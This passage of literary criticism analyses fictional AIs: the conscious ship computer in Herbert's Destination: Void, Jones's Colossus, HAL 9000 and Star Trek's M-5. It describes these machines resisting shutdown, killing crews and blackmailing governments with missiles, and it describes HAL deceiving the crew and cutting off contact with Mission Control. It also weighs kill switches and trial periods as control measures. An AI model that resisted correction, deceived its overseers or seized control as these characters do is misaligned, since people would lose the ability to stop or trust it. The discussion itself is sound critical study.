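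*AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer* (He, 2025) treats Vulcan 3 as a conscious agent and describes its creation as a paradox, because people design a superior intelligence that ends up controlling them. This is only partly right, since the nations handed over control by law in 1993, long before anybody in the novel discovers that the computer is conscious. A panopticon, a prison in which an unseen guard can watch every inmate, is also an odd model for a machine that cannot see a worldwide rebellion, though the word fits Unity's ambitions better.

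### Building a conscious machine far from Earth

Herbert, best known for *Dune* (1965), published the magazine version of *Destination: Void* as "Do I Wake or Dream?" in the August 1965 *Galaxy*. Author Wars' bibliographical page *Do I Wake or Dream?* lists only that issue, so the magazine apparently didn't serialize it. Herbert expanded the story for the June 1966 paperback. He revised it again in 1978, according to Telltale Books' *Destination*.

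The starship *Earthling* is travelling to Tau Ceti with thousands of colonists in hibernation. A living human brain, removed from its body and wired into the ship, is supposed to run it, but the brain and both its replacements have broken down. Several of the crew are dead. The survivors include John Bickel, an engineer, Gerrill Timberlake, who looks after life support, and Raja Flattery, the chaplain and psychiatrist. They wake a doctor, Prudence Weygand, to help. The ship is too complicated for four people to control by hand for long, so they decide to make its computer conscious.

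The people who sent the crew had planned for the ship's brains to fail. An earlier project had tried to create an artificial consciousness on an island in Puget Sound, Washington. Its last message warned of a "rogue consciousness". There was a slaughter, and then the island vanished. The planners moved the work into space, hoping that a talented crew would succeed if their lives depended on it. They had sent out other ships on the same terms, and all had failed.

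Distance gives Earth some protection. A machine that explodes, poisons its surroundings or takes over nearby equipment cannot harm people on another planet. If the planners are determined to have a conscious machine, and have already lost an island, it makes sense to hold the next experiment away from Earth.

Moving the experiment to a ship puts the crew and the sleeping colonists at risk, though they haven't agreed to take part, and doesn't make it any less likely to go wrong. The move may even make an accident more likely. In a laboratory on Earth, engineers could disconnect a machine that was behaving strangely and go home. Bickel has to experiment with the computer that keeps everyone on board alive, using whatever is in the ship's stores, while the whole crew is frightened and short of time.

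The planners also want the discovery for themselves, which limits how isolated the ship can be. If the crew succeed and radio home a description of the machine, people on Earth will be able to build one, and distance will have protected them only until the message arrived. If the planners refuse to use what they learn, they will have risked thousands of lives for very little. They could insist on years of evidence that the machine is safe before copying it, which would be the best use of isolation, but that evidence would have to come from the crew or the machine itself.

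The planners assume that a dangerous machine will stay where its builders put it. But when the computer becomes conscious, it takes the ship to Tau Ceti at once, a journey that should have lasted centuries. It could presumably reach Earth just as easily. The planners are isolating the machine because they don't know what it can do, so they can't know how far away is far enough. The missing island might have made them less confident in their plan.

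In *Unwise Child*, Garrett (1962) has people isolate a robot that already exists. Snookums, a very capable robot whose nursemaid is a child psychologist, works out how to build his own superbombs. His keepers decide to take him to a distant planet, so they set up Operation Brainchild and commission a ship called the *Branchell*. Their plan makes more sense than Herbert's in one respect, since they know which danger they are moving and roughly how large an area it could destroy. According to a summary on Fantastic Fiction, the ship's medical officer is murdered during the voyage and Snookums seems to be guilty, which leaves the engineer who designed the ship's power plant to investigate. Moving Snookums makes people on Earth safer from the bombs, but it shuts the crew in with either a dangerous robot or a murderer who is letting the robot take the blame.

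### The man with orders to destroy the ship

Besides relying on distance, the planners in *Destination: Void* give Flattery secret orders to destroy the *Earthling* if the crew create another rogue consciousness that could threaten humanity. His official work provides an excuse to watch the others closely, and he knows far more about the voyage's real purpose than they are supposed to.

Keeping the orders secret helps protect the device, since Bickel or a conscious computer might disable it if they knew about it. But secret orders can't deter anyone, because a threat only works on those who know about it. The purpose of the orders is incapacitation, and achieving it would kill every colonist.

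Flattery has to recognise when to act, but the crew spend much of the novel arguing about what consciousness is, so he has no agreed sign that the computer has it. Consciousness alone wouldn't make the computer dangerous, so he also needs to know what it wants and what it can do. Bickel understands the machine best and is the most determined to finish it, so Flattery is relying partly on explanations from someone whose work he may have to destroy.

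If he acts too early, he kills thousands of people and ends an experiment that might have succeeded, but if he waits for proof, the proof may be something the machine does once he can no longer stop it. He will die with everybody else, which could make him hesitate when he ought to act. A man who was exhausted or had come to hate the machine on religious grounds might act too early.

A second person would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. Suppose that two people each have a one in ten chance of missing a real danger, and a one in ten chance of seeing a danger that isn't there. If both have to agree before the ship is destroyed, the chance of destroying it over a false alarm falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of failing to act on a real danger rises to 19 per cent. If either can act alone, the chance of destroying it over a false alarm is 19 per cent and the chance of failing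 to act is 1 per cent. These figures assume that their mistakes are independent, but two people on the same ship, listening to the same engineer, would often be wrong together.

The planners therefore had to decide which mistake was worse, and they seem to have feared a rogue machine more than the loss of another ship. That explains why they would let Flattery act without consulting anybody, but not why they trusted his judgement so completely. They chose and trained him, but they had never seen a conscious machine that anybody could study, so they could hardly have taught him what a safe one looks like.

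The planners also controlled what the crew knew, much as Dill controlled what Vulcan 3 knew. This failed in both cases because an intelligent engineer, like a computer, can reason from a gap in the evidence. Bickel notices that too much about the ship's misfortunes looks arranged, and begins to suspect that the planners meant the crew to end up in this position. He then has reason to wonder what else they have hidden on board, and whether one of his colleagues is part of it.

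The safeguard doesn't decide the outcome. The computer becomes conscious, the ship survives, and the passengers arrive at a world where they can live. The machine then tells the crew they must decide how to worship it. Because it has saved them from dying in space, it doesn't much resemble the thing that destroyed the island, but it has complete power over them. Flattery's orders covered a machine that threatened humanity, but gave him no guidance about one that looks after its passengers and expects worship in return.

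## D. F. Jones's Colossus: the computer that puts its designer under surveillance

Herbert's planners made sure that somebody on the *Earthling* could destroy their machine. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government deliberately builds a computer that nobody can switch off and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles. The computer then takes over the world by threatening to use the missiles. The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps most of the plot but changes several of the details below.

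### Why nobody can touch Colossus

Jones, an Englishman who had been a naval officer in the Second World War, set the book in a country called the United States of North America. Charles Forbin, who has led the project for twelve years, goes to the White House to report that Colossus is ready. The President mentions that Forbin was in diapers when Truman held office, which puts the story around the 1990s. The President is tired of being responsible for millions of lives and looks forward to handing over the burden.

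His strategic reasons are better than his personal one. A nuclear threat prevents an attack only if the enemy believes that somebody will carry it out. After an attack, a president might be dead or might refuse to kill millions of people for no purpose, and an enemy could gamble on that. A computer deep under the Rocky Mountains would not hesitate, and it would not start a war in a panic, as a person might. Colossus needs no officers, unlike SAGE, the real air-defence system, in which officers still directed the fighters.

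For this to work, Colossus must also be out of its own side's reach, because a spy or a mutineer could use any switch that the President could use. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the phrase "no human being can touch Colossus" in its notice of the American edition. The fear of insiders turns out to be justified, because Jack Fisher, a leading mathematician and one of the duty chiefs in the Colossus Programming Office, is a Soviet agent. If there had been a switch in that office, he could have reached it.

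But the seal that stops Fisher from tampering with Colossus also stops Forbin from repairing it. It would also protect any mistakes inside, so sealing the machine makes sense only if the builders are certain that Colossus will do what they want in situations they haven't imagined.

Forbin has doubts about Colossus. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, he tells the President about an insecticide that wiped out the insects that ate red mites. The mites multiplied until the Army had to burn thousands of acres. People recovered partly because they could withdraw the insecticide. With Colossus, he says, "The whole point is the Project's unstoppability." The President replies that they can tackle lesser problems as they crop up, although the design prevents this.

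The President has some excuse, since Forbin admits that he is going on instinct and cannot name a fault. But Forbin also tells him that Colossus did its own final check, which should have worried them both. Someone had suggested this when Forbin's staff could find nothing more to correct, and researchers at Yale studied the idea for a week and concluded that Colossus would do the job better than people could. Colossus examined itself for three days and nights, and was satisfied just over an hour before Forbin's meeting.

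A self-check of this kind can find a broken circuit, but it is much less useful for finding out whether Colossus's aims match its builders', because Colossus would be judging its aims by those same aims. Few other people could have raised this problem. The President complains that secrecy has prevented detailed discussion, and he has discussed the announcement only in general terms with his head of psychological warfare. He tells Forbin that a better brain is what they have been working for, and orders him to activate Colossus in about two days.

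### Two computers and a broken link

Soon after the President tells the world about Colossus, the computer reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine. The Soviet government then reveals Guardian, its own defence computer. In the film, the director of the CIA admits that his agency had noticed a large project but didn't know what it was.

Colossus asks to communicate with Guardian. Forbin had not expected it to ask for anything, and it is working over a hundred times faster than his team predicted. He agrees to the link because finding out about a Soviet weapon seems to be part of Colossus's job. In the film, the President hopes to learn what Guardian can do.

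The two machines begin with mathematics, which in the film means the two times table. They soon exchange theories that no scientist knows, faster than either country's staff can follow. Experts on both sides watch the messages closely, but they can't tell whether the computers are giving away military secrets. In Sheckley's story, nobody had read the messages that the watchbirds sent one another.

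The two leaders therefore agree to cut the link, which is the only part of the system they can still control. The computers demand that the leaders restore it, and when they refuse, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian launches one at Texas. Neither computer will shoot down the missile heading for its own country until the link is working again.

In the novel, the leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles in flight, though the explosions kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The American government falsely announces that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviet government blames a meteorite.

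The exchange of missiles is closer to blackmail than to punishment, since the computers offer to stop the attack if the leaders obey, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as a punishment for cutting the link. The threat works because everyone knows that no human can call the missiles off, which is also the reason the President gave for building Colossus.

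### Cameras on Forbin

Forbin consults Kupri, the scientist who created Guardian, about how to regain control. In the film, where his name is Kuprin, the two meet secretly in Europe. Colossus finds out and orders Forbin home, and Soviet agents kill Kuprin because the computers have threatened to destroy Moscow. In the novel, Guardian has agents execute and behead Kupri for "anti-machine activities". Other Guardian scientists die because the computers consider them redundant.

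Colossus keeps Forbin alive but watches him constantly through cameras and microphones. Jones prepares for this in the first chapter by describing how the government watches its own people. The President's bodyguards undergo psychoanalysis every three months, live in special housing and must report any personal problem they cannot solve. Cameras cover the public rooms and corridors of the White House, and Forbin wouldn't be surprised to find one behind the toilet-paper holder in the President's bathroom. Forbin himself has lived under similar scrutiny for ten years.

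Forbin believes that Colossus will make nearly all of the President's security unnecessary, presumably because an enemy would gain little by killing or capturing a president who no longer controls the missiles. He doesn't foresee that Colossus will deal with humanity through him, which will make him the most important man in the world, or that it will want to know everything he does. Forbin has to bargain for his privacy, whereas the President could dismiss his guards with a nod and have an aide switch off the intercom.

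Forbin tells Colossus that he has a mistress and needs to be alone with her. Cleo Markham, a colleague who is attracted to him, poses as his mistress and carries messages between him and the rest of the staff. In the film, Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires a woman. Forbin says every night, Colossus distinguishes between wanting and requiring, and they settle on four.

This trick is clever because Colossus has no good way to check it. The computer can measure how long Forbin sleeps, but it has to take a person's word on whether people need privacy for sex. Thornberg also relied on a computer's inability to check what it was told when he invented Sam Hall.

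### The sabotage and the penalties

The conspirators cannot reach the computer, so they plan to have technicians gradually disable the warheads on both sides during routine maintenance. The plan is sensible because Colossus can enforce its orders only as long as it can carry out its threats. In the film, the technicians are to replace the triggers with fakes over three years. Colossus then orders both countries to aim their missiles at nations it does not yet control, which gives the technicians an excuse to work much faster.

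Some of the film's programmers also try to overload Colossus with an altered test program. The attempt fails, and Colossus has them executed outside their workplace. It orders their bodies to be left there for 24 hours, then names their replacements.

In the novel, Colossus detects the tampering at an American silo, explodes the warhead there, and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. In the film, Colossus says it has been watching the sabotage all along. During a worldwide broadcast it detonates two missiles, one in each country, killing thousands of people. It says it is doing this "so that you will learn by experience that I do not tolerate interference".

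The conspirators had found a private place to talk in Forbin's bedroom, but their plot required them to work on weapons that Colossus controlled, so Colossus didn't need to overhear them to discover the plot.

The attack on Los Angeles, unlike the earlier launches, is a punishment. The sabotage had already failed, and no concession could have saved the city. The attack is meant to deter, but the people it kills had nothing to do with the warheads. A court would normally refuse to punish one person for another's act, even to prevent crime. Colossus's builders gave it no such scruple. They built it to restrain another country's government by threatening its population, and it now threatens their own population to restrain them.

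Colossus seems to care very little about retribution. Kupri and Forbin both plot against the computers, but only Kupri is beheaded. Forbin keeps his job because Colossus still has a use for him. After the destruction of Los Angeles, Forbin asks Colossus to kill him too, and it refuses. Asimov's Machines are much gentler with their opponents.

### Is its rule worth having?

Colossus does carry out its original task. It has ended the arms race, and in the film it offers people a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead". It tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion and that people are better off under its rule than under one another's.

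The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction summarises the film's message as a preference for being "human and idiotic" over surrendering to machines, even at the risk of a Third World War. This preference is harder to defend than it sounds, because a full nuclear war would kill far more people than Colossus does. If such a war was very likely, someone could reasonably choose Colossus. But nobody in the story knows how likely it was, and anyone who chooses Colossus has to trust it to go on treating people well when they can't remove it. The early signs are poor, since Colossus evicts everyone on the Isle of Wight to make room for its first big project, a more advanced computer. In the film it chooses Crete, which has 500,000 inhabitants.

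Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it. The film ends with Forbin's answer, "Never!" The novel adds "Never?", leaving the reader to decide whether he is weakening. Jones wrote two sequels. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, the last one leaves Colossus as the guardian of humanity until people have learned to guard themselves. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* criticizes the sequels for weakening the first book's warning.

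### When could they still have stopped it?

Refusing the link would probably not have saved anybody. Colossus already had the missiles when it asked for the link, and it was prepared to use them when the leaders cut it. Leaving the link in place would have avoided the first launches, but the two computers would have kept growing more capable together.

A secret switch is a more promising idea. The government could have divided control of it among several people, so that Fisher could not have used it alone. This would have made the threat of retaliation a little less certain, since an enemy might capture or persuade all of them, but it would have given the President a way to turn Colossus off when it launched its missile. However, if only the Americans had kept a switch, using it would have left them facing Guardian, the armed Soviet computer, and the President might not have dared. Both governments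 needed a switch, and each had to believe that the other would use it. They had hidden the existence of their computers from each other, so it is hard to see how they could have agreed on this in advance.

The simplest change would have been for the President to run Colossus for a year without letting it launch anything, while officers compared its advice with their own. Its unexpected speed and its request to talk to Guardian appeared soon after activation, and it didn't try to hide either. Forbin would then have had evidence to support his instinct while he could still turn the machine off. This trial would have caught Colossus, though it would not expose a computer that behaved well until it received the missiles, as Nestor 10 behaved like the ordinary robots for as long as it could. During the trial, the country would have run only the risks it had lived with since the 1940s.

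### How readers and audiences received it

Early reviewers liked the novel. Kirkus Reviews called it "a big subject handled with precision and assurance". Alastair Bevan, writing in the British magazine *SF Impulse* in February 1967, thought the theme familiar but found the book compulsively readable. Hachette Australia quotes praise from the *New York Times*, *Publishers Weekly* and the *Sunday Citizen*, but undated compliments chosen by a publisher are weak evidence of what reviewers generally thought. Reviewers treated *Colossus* as a good thriller on a subject that other writers had already covered, and nothing in these notices suggests that people in 1966 and 1967 saw it as a landmark.

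The film did badly in cinemas. Universal opened it without publicity at one New York cinema (on 4 May 1970, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*), where it took $7,473 in its first week. The studio withdrew it and tried again in Los Angeles in August under the longer title. In October it played on 37 screens in and around New York and earned a disappointing $150,000. By then the trade paper *Variety* had counted $308,828 in total, against a budget of about $2 million. *Variety* did not track every cinema, so the real figure was higher, but the film's audience that year must still have been very small compared with that of a successful release.

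Critics liked the film more than the public did. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* said it was no *Dr. Strangelove* but praised its humour and intelligence. The film received a Hugo nomination in 1971, and in 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*.

Scalar's *Colossus* connects the film with anxiety about computer networks, because the film reached cinemas a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. Some viewers may have associated the two in 1970. But ARPANET's first connection cannot explain where the story came from, since Jones had published his account of two computers communicating with each other three years earlier.

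## HAL 9000 and Star Trek's M-5: two computers shut down in 1968

Nobody in Jones's novel manages to switch Colossus off, but American audiences saw two other murderous computers shut down within four weeks of each other in the spring of 1968. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", which NBC broadcast on 8 March, a computer called M-5 takes over a starship, kills hundreds of people, and then shuts itself down because it accepts that a murderer must die. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which opened on 2 April, the computer HAL 9000 instead begs an astronaut to stop as he dismantles its mind. The likeness is probably a coincidence. The *Star Trek* team had finished filming the episode in December 1967, and Kubrick had been working on his film for years with Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel alongside their screenplay.

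### A fault that nobody can find

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on its way to Jupiter (Saturn in the novel). Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. HAL tells a BBC interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake.

HAL asks Bowman whether he has any doubts about the mission. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on its psychology report about the crew, and HAL agrees. It then announces that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the main antenna pointing at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Bowman goes out in a small pod, brings the unit in and tests it, but finds nothing wrong. HAL suggests putting the unit back and letting it fail so they can trace the cause. This is a sensible experiment, because within three days everybody will know whether HAL was right, and they would lose contact with Earth only while they fitted a replacement.

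Mission Control radios that, according to its identical 9000 computer on Earth, HAL has made a mistake. The controllers can hardly believe it and are still checking.

Mission Control uses the twin for a second opinion, whereas the second computer in each SAGE pair was a standby. When two identical machines disagree, either one of them is wrong or they are working from different information, and nobody can tell from the disagreement alone which one to believe. Bowman's test breaks the tie in the twin's favor, since he found nothing wrong with the unit either. In the novel, Mission Control has two of these computers, and both contradict HAL. Comparing identical computers is a poor way to catch a flaw in their shared design, because they would all have it and would all agree, but it is a much better way to catch something that has happened to only one of them.

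HAL replies that the cause must be human error, as it always has been. The reply makes sense if no 9000 ever makes a mistake, because two of them could then contradict each other only if a person had given one of them bad data or bad instructions. Rejecting it means giving up the perfect record. The philosopher Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a reprint of a chapter from the 1990s, considers that record the weakest point in Clarke's story. A computer that reasons heuristically takes calculated risks to avoid searching through every possibility, so it must sometimes be wrong. He quotes Alan Turing's 1946 remark that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent".

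Bowman and Poole want to talk about this in private, but HAL can hear them all over the ship. They climb into a pod, pretending that its radio needs attention, and switch off the communications. When HAL doesn't respond to Bowman's order to rotate the pod, they conclude that it can't hear them. Poole says that HAL controls every part of the ship, so if it proves to be malfunctioning he doesn't "see any choice but disconnection" (quoted in Shmoop's *Technology Quotes*). Bowman agrees but thinks it would be tricky. They would have to cut off HAL's higher functions without disturbing the automatic systems that keep them alive, and then let a computer on Earth run the mission. He also wonders what HAL would think about it, since nobody has ever disconnected a 9000.

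The astronauts have checked that HAL can't hear them in the pod, but they have forgotten that it can see them, and it reads their lips through the window.

At this point Bowman and Poole have agreed to put the unit back, as HAL suggested, and to disconnect HAL only if the unit goes on working. HAL uses Poole's own pod to kill him while he is outside the ship on his way to replace the unit, so the experiment never takes place. If HAL had been sure of its prediction, it would have had a good reason to let him finish. Bowman rushes out in another pod, without his helmet, to recover Poole. While he is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping scientists. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

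The novel has no secret conversation. Instead, Mission Control radios the astronauts that HAL's trouble looks like a programming conflict and that they should disconnect the computer and switch to control from Earth. The voice fades before it reaches the instructions because the antenna has lost its lock on Earth. HAL controls the antenna, so it could cut off the instructions for its own disconnection.

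### The secret HAL had to keep

In Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because it has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. An alien object buried on the Moon has sent a signal towards Saturn, and *Discovery* is really going there to investigate. The three sleeping scientists know this, but Bowman and Poole weren't told because they would be on television during the first weeks of the flight, and the planners thought their manner would give the secret away. HAL's purpose is to process information without distorting or hiding it, and Clarke describes the conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" as slowly destroying the computer. He compares HAL to a neurotic who can't observe his own symptoms.

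Earth monitors HAL's performance over the radio link, and Clarke writes that the link has become like the voice of a conscience that HAL can no longer fully obey. HAL is trying to break off contact with the people who check it, although it would never admit this, even to itself. This explains why it reports a working part as faulty, and why it picks the part that keeps the antenna pointing at Earth.

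In Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer*, an official hides a rebellion from a computer. The planners of the *Discovery* mission instead have the computer, HAL, deceive Bowman and Poole, the two people best placed to notice that it is going wrong. Bowman and Poole can see that HAL has made a mistake, but they can't work out why, because the reason is secret. The cause is human error, as HAL claims, but the error was in the orders HAL was given.

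According to the novel, HAL might have learned to live with the conflict over keeping the secret if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. HAL has never slept, so it does not know that it could wake up again, and it thinks disconnection means death. It also has orders to carry on with the mission alone in an emergency. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Clarke gave a simpler explanation, that once the crew were dead, HAL would no longer have to lie to them and could obey both sets of instructions. That accounts for the attacks on Poole and Bowman, but HAL never had to lie to the three sleepers, because they already knew the secret. Their deaths are easier to understand if HAL was afraid that they would wake up and help Bowman.

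The film doesn't explain any of this. Centauri Dreams' *The People's Space Odyssey* (2020) includes HAL's motive among the mysteries the film leaves the audience to ponder. A careful viewer can partly work out the novel's account. HAL mentions the odd rumours and secrecy surrounding the mission just before it reports the fault, and a recorded briefing that plays after HAL shuts down reveals that only HAL had known the mission's purpose during the voyage. But HAL could also have invented the fault as part of a plan to isolate the ship, or it could have broken down. HAL also misdescribes a move in a chess game with Poole, who doesn't notice. Some viewers take this as an early symptom, but it could equally be the screenwriters' mistake.

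Earlier drafts were clearer about whose side the computer was on. In one, it is a walking robot called Socrates, which cites Asimov's First Law when it refuses an order to turn off the oxygen of two hibernating men. The Register's *2001* (2018) describes an early script with a second, benevolent HAL determined to thwart its evil twin. Kubrick and Clarke dropped both ideas. In the finished film, the second computer only gives an opinion from hundreds of millions of miles away, and HAL has no First Law to stop it from letting the hibernating men die.

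### Repair, self-defence or execution?

Bowman gets back into the ship by blowing himself out of the pod and into an emergency airlock. He puts on a helmet, goes to the small room that holds HAL's memory, and starts to unlock the modules one at a time.

HAL asks Bowman what he is doing and says it is entitled to an answer, but Bowman doesn't give one. HAL then admits to "some very poor decisions", promises that its work will be back to normal, advises Bowman to take a stress pill, and declares its enthusiasm for the mission. When none of this works, it says it is afraid and can feel its mind going. Near the end it goes back to its earliest lessons and offers to sing a song, and Bowman tells it to go ahead. It sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly until it stops. Clarke had heard a real computer perform the song at Bell Laboratories a few years before.

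The two astronauts had repair in mind when they talked in the pod, and Bowman follows their plan by removing HAL's higher functions and leaving the automatic systems alone. HAL more or less volunteers for repair when it promises to improve. But Bowman isn't trying to find out what is wrong, and nobody on board could repair HAL even if he found the fault.

Bowman has a very strong claim to self-defence. HAL has killed everybody else and has just tried to leave him to die outside. It controls the doors and the air, and he has nowhere to go and nobody to help him. Even if he goes on removing modules after HAL has become harmless, perhaps by the time it is singing, he has no way to tell when that point has come, and a partly dismantled HAL might be more dangerous than an intact one.

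Incapacitation best describes what Bowman does to HAL. He and Poole had planned the same operation before HAL had hurt anyone, so Bowman doesn't need to believe that HAL deserves it. He may believe so anyway. He has just had to let go of Poole's body to save himself and is probably angry, but Kubrick doesn't reveal what he is thinking.

The scene still looks a lot like an execution. *2001*, a page in Scalar's series on fictional computers, says that the human and the computer trade places, with Bowman working in near silence as HAL had when it killed the sleepers. Kubrick clearly meant the two scenes to look alike, but HAL's victims were asleep and had done nothing. An execution also normally follows a charge and a verdict, and HAL asks for something similar when it says it is entitled to an answer. Bowman's silence makes the scene feel crueller, but it also makes the disconnection less like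 a punishment, because he never tells HAL that it is suffering for what it did.

Dennett, imagining himself as HAL's defence lawyer, argues that disabling HAL was a morally serious act, but was assault rather than murder, because Bowman removed the memory units without smashing them. In his view HAL is in a coma. He is right about the hardware, and HAL's designer does revive HAL in the 1982 sequel. But nobody in the 1968 versions plans to wake HAL, and a permanent coma is not much better for the patient than death.

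Dennett also asks whether HAL could be guilty of murder. The law requires a guilty mind, which usually means a purpose or a belief, and even a chess computer has something like these. He thinks moral responsibility also requires beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. HAL appears to have them, since it complains that it can't rid itself of a suspicion. He then considers whether HAL has an excuse. It may have gone insane, its training may have been closer to brainwashing than to education, or it may have killed in self-defence because it didn't know that disconnection was reversible.

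Self-defence is a weak excuse for killing Poole, who was only putting a part back on the antenna, and a weaker one for killing three people in hibernation. Insanity is a more convincing excuse, at least in the novel, where conflicting orders have damaged HAL's judgement. If HAL was insane, it would be unfair to punish it, but Bowman would have at least as much reason to disconnect it.

### A starship with a crew of twenty

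Richard Daystrom, who invented M-5, was in his twenties when he designed the computers that Starfleet's ships already use, and he has done nothing as good since. Laurence N. Wolfe, a mathematician, wrote the first version of the episode, which was mostly about Daystrom and his machine. According to the fan-written episode guide *The Ultimate Computer*, the script editor D. C. Fontana rewrote it to concentrate on Captain Kirk's fear that a machine will replace him.

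Starfleet tests M-5 on Kirk's ship, the *Enterprise*. It removes all but 20 of the crew of 430 and gives M-5 control of everything, including the weapons. M-5 begins well. It puts the ship into orbit around a planet and chooses a landing party, leaving out Kirk and the ship's doctor, McCoy, as "non-essential personnel". In a surprise drill it outfights two other starships with the ship's phasers (beam weapons) at a hundredth of their normal power. Meanwhile it turns off lights and life support on some decks and draws more and more power for itself. Daystrom says, correctly, that nobody is using those decks, but his only explanation for the increased power use is that M-5 needs it.

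Then M-5 changes course to attack the *Woden*, an automated ore freighter that poses no threat, and destroys it. The *Woden* has no crew, so Kirk gets a warning without anyone being killed, but he can't act on it. When he tries to turn M-5 off, a force field that M-5 has put around itself throws him back. When Ensign Harper tries to disconnect its power supply, M-5 sends a beam directly to the ship's engines to draw power from them, and the beam kills him. Spock, the science officer, and Scott, the chief engineer, then try to bypass M-5's control of the ship's steering, but M-5 has already moved the controls to another circuit and left the old one live as a decoy.

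The American government sealed Colossus on purpose, but nobody at Starfleet seems to have decided that M-5 should be impossible to switch off. M-5 prevents the crew from shutting it down during the trial, and Starfleet had given it live torpedoes without first checking whether anyone could still stop it. Starfleet could easily have run the survey and the first drills on a ship without torpedoes.

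After the failed bypass, Spock asks Daystrom about M-5's design. Daystrom says he has impressed human "engrams", or patterns of memory and personality, on its circuits. He later admits they are his own. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, another of the Scalar pages, describes the emotional profile he copied as unstable, and Spock thinks M-5's urge to preserve itself probably comes from the same source. Nobody who agreed to the trial appears to have known about the engrams. Whenever M-5 did something odd, Kirk had to ask Daystrom, whose own engrams were in the machine, to explain it.

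Four starships arrive for the main exercise, led by Commodore Wesley in the *Lexington*. M-5 fires on them at full power, and Kirk can't warn them because it has cut off voice communication. The attack kills 53 people on the *Lexington* and everyone on the *Excalibur*. Wesley thinks Kirk is responsible and asks for permission to destroy the *Enterprise*.

### How Kirk argues M-5 to death

Daystrom first tries to reason with M-5. He tells it that killing breaks civil and moral laws that people have lived by for thousands of years. According to Sixties City's summary, M-5 replies that it was only trying to defend itself. Daystrom soon strays from the argument and raves about colleagues who laughed at him, until Spock knocks him unconscious.

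Kirk takes over. M-5 tells him that it must survive in order to protect people, which, as Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* notices, is basically a speech that Daystrom made earlier. Kirk asks whether it has to survive by murder. M-5 answers that it cannot murder, and he leads it through the following steps:

1. Murder is "contrary to the laws of man and God". M-5 offers this itself, as the reason why it can't be a murderer.
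2. M-5 attacked the *Excalibur*, and everyone aboard is dead. Kirk tells it to scan the ship, and it finds no life.
3. Killing those people was murder. Kirk asserts this.
4. The penalty for murder is death. Kirk asks what the penalty is, and M-5 tells him.
5. A murderer ought to pay the penalty, even if nobody else is in a position to impose it. Kirk assumes this when he asks how M-5 will pay.

M-5 concludes, "This unit must die."

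Kirk supplies no moral principles apart from the assumption in step 5. M-5 believes that murder is wrong and that murderers must die, and it believes this because Daystrom does, or once did. According to TrekCore's summary, M-5 is penitent because the crime would have appalled Daystrom. Kirk only has to make M-5 look at what it has done, and he could not have persuaded it that murder matters if it had not already thought so.

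Step 3 is the weakest. Killing someone isn't always murder, and M-5 may have believed that the four ships were really attacking. Daystrom had insisted earlier that M-5 was learning to defend itself, not to kill. If he was right, M-5 made a terrible mistake about the danger it was in, and a court would want to know how honest and reasonable that mistake was. Kirk doesn't ask what M-5 believed when it fired, and M-5, which had pleaded self-defence to Daystrom a few minutes before, doesn't mention it again.

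Step 4 misstates Federation law. An earlier *Star Trek* story had established that only one offence still carried the death penalty, and it wasn't murder. The episode guide suggests that M-5 may be giving its own opinion, or Daystrom's, about what the penalty should be. Green's review for the website TrekToday, *The Ultimate Computer*, calls this one of Daystrom's "surprisingly old-fashioned values". Kirk ought to know the law, but he lets the mistake stand, which is understandable with three crews still in danger. As a result, M-5 condemns itself under a law that doesn't exist.

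The same argument would fail with Colossus, which considers killing thousands of people justified if it brings obedience and peace. HAL would probably have rejected it too, at least while it had the advantage, because it puts the mission above the lives of the crew. Kirk might have got as far as the third step with Sheckley's watchbirds, because once they have decided that they are living organisms, their own lethal shocks fit their definition of murder. But they have no rule about penalties and no instruction to feel guilty.

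A few months earlier, Kirk had beaten another machine with an argument that did not depend on morality. In "The Changeling" (1967), a space probe called Nomad destroys anything imperfect and has mistaken Kirk for the man who created it. The *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015) recounts that Kirk tells Nomad this was an error, and so it must "sterilize" itself. Nomad only needs to apply its own rule consistently, while M-5 also has to believe that it did wrong and owes something for it.

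Green wonders whether an M-5 with Kirk's mind would have been very different. It might never have fired on the other ships. If it had, it would have been harder to argue with, because a copy of Kirk would presumably know that the Federation doesn't execute murderers.

### Force and consent

M-5's shutdown is the clearest punishment of a machine in these stories. The officials who sank Pimmy in a river acted out of fear, and Susan Calvin destroyed Herbie in a rage, without asking whether it agreed. M-5 accepts that it has committed a crime and deserves to die, so the shutdown is retribution from its point of view. Kirk wants only to incapacitate M-5 so that it stops shooting, and would no doubt have been just as satisfied to unplug it.

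HAL shows no such guilt. It calls the killings "poor decisions", as if it had mismanaged something, and says it will do better in future. Bowman doesn't need it to feel guilty, because his method works on any computer he can physically reach, whatever it believes. But he nearly dies reaching HAL, whereas Kirk's method works even though a force field keeps him away from M-5.

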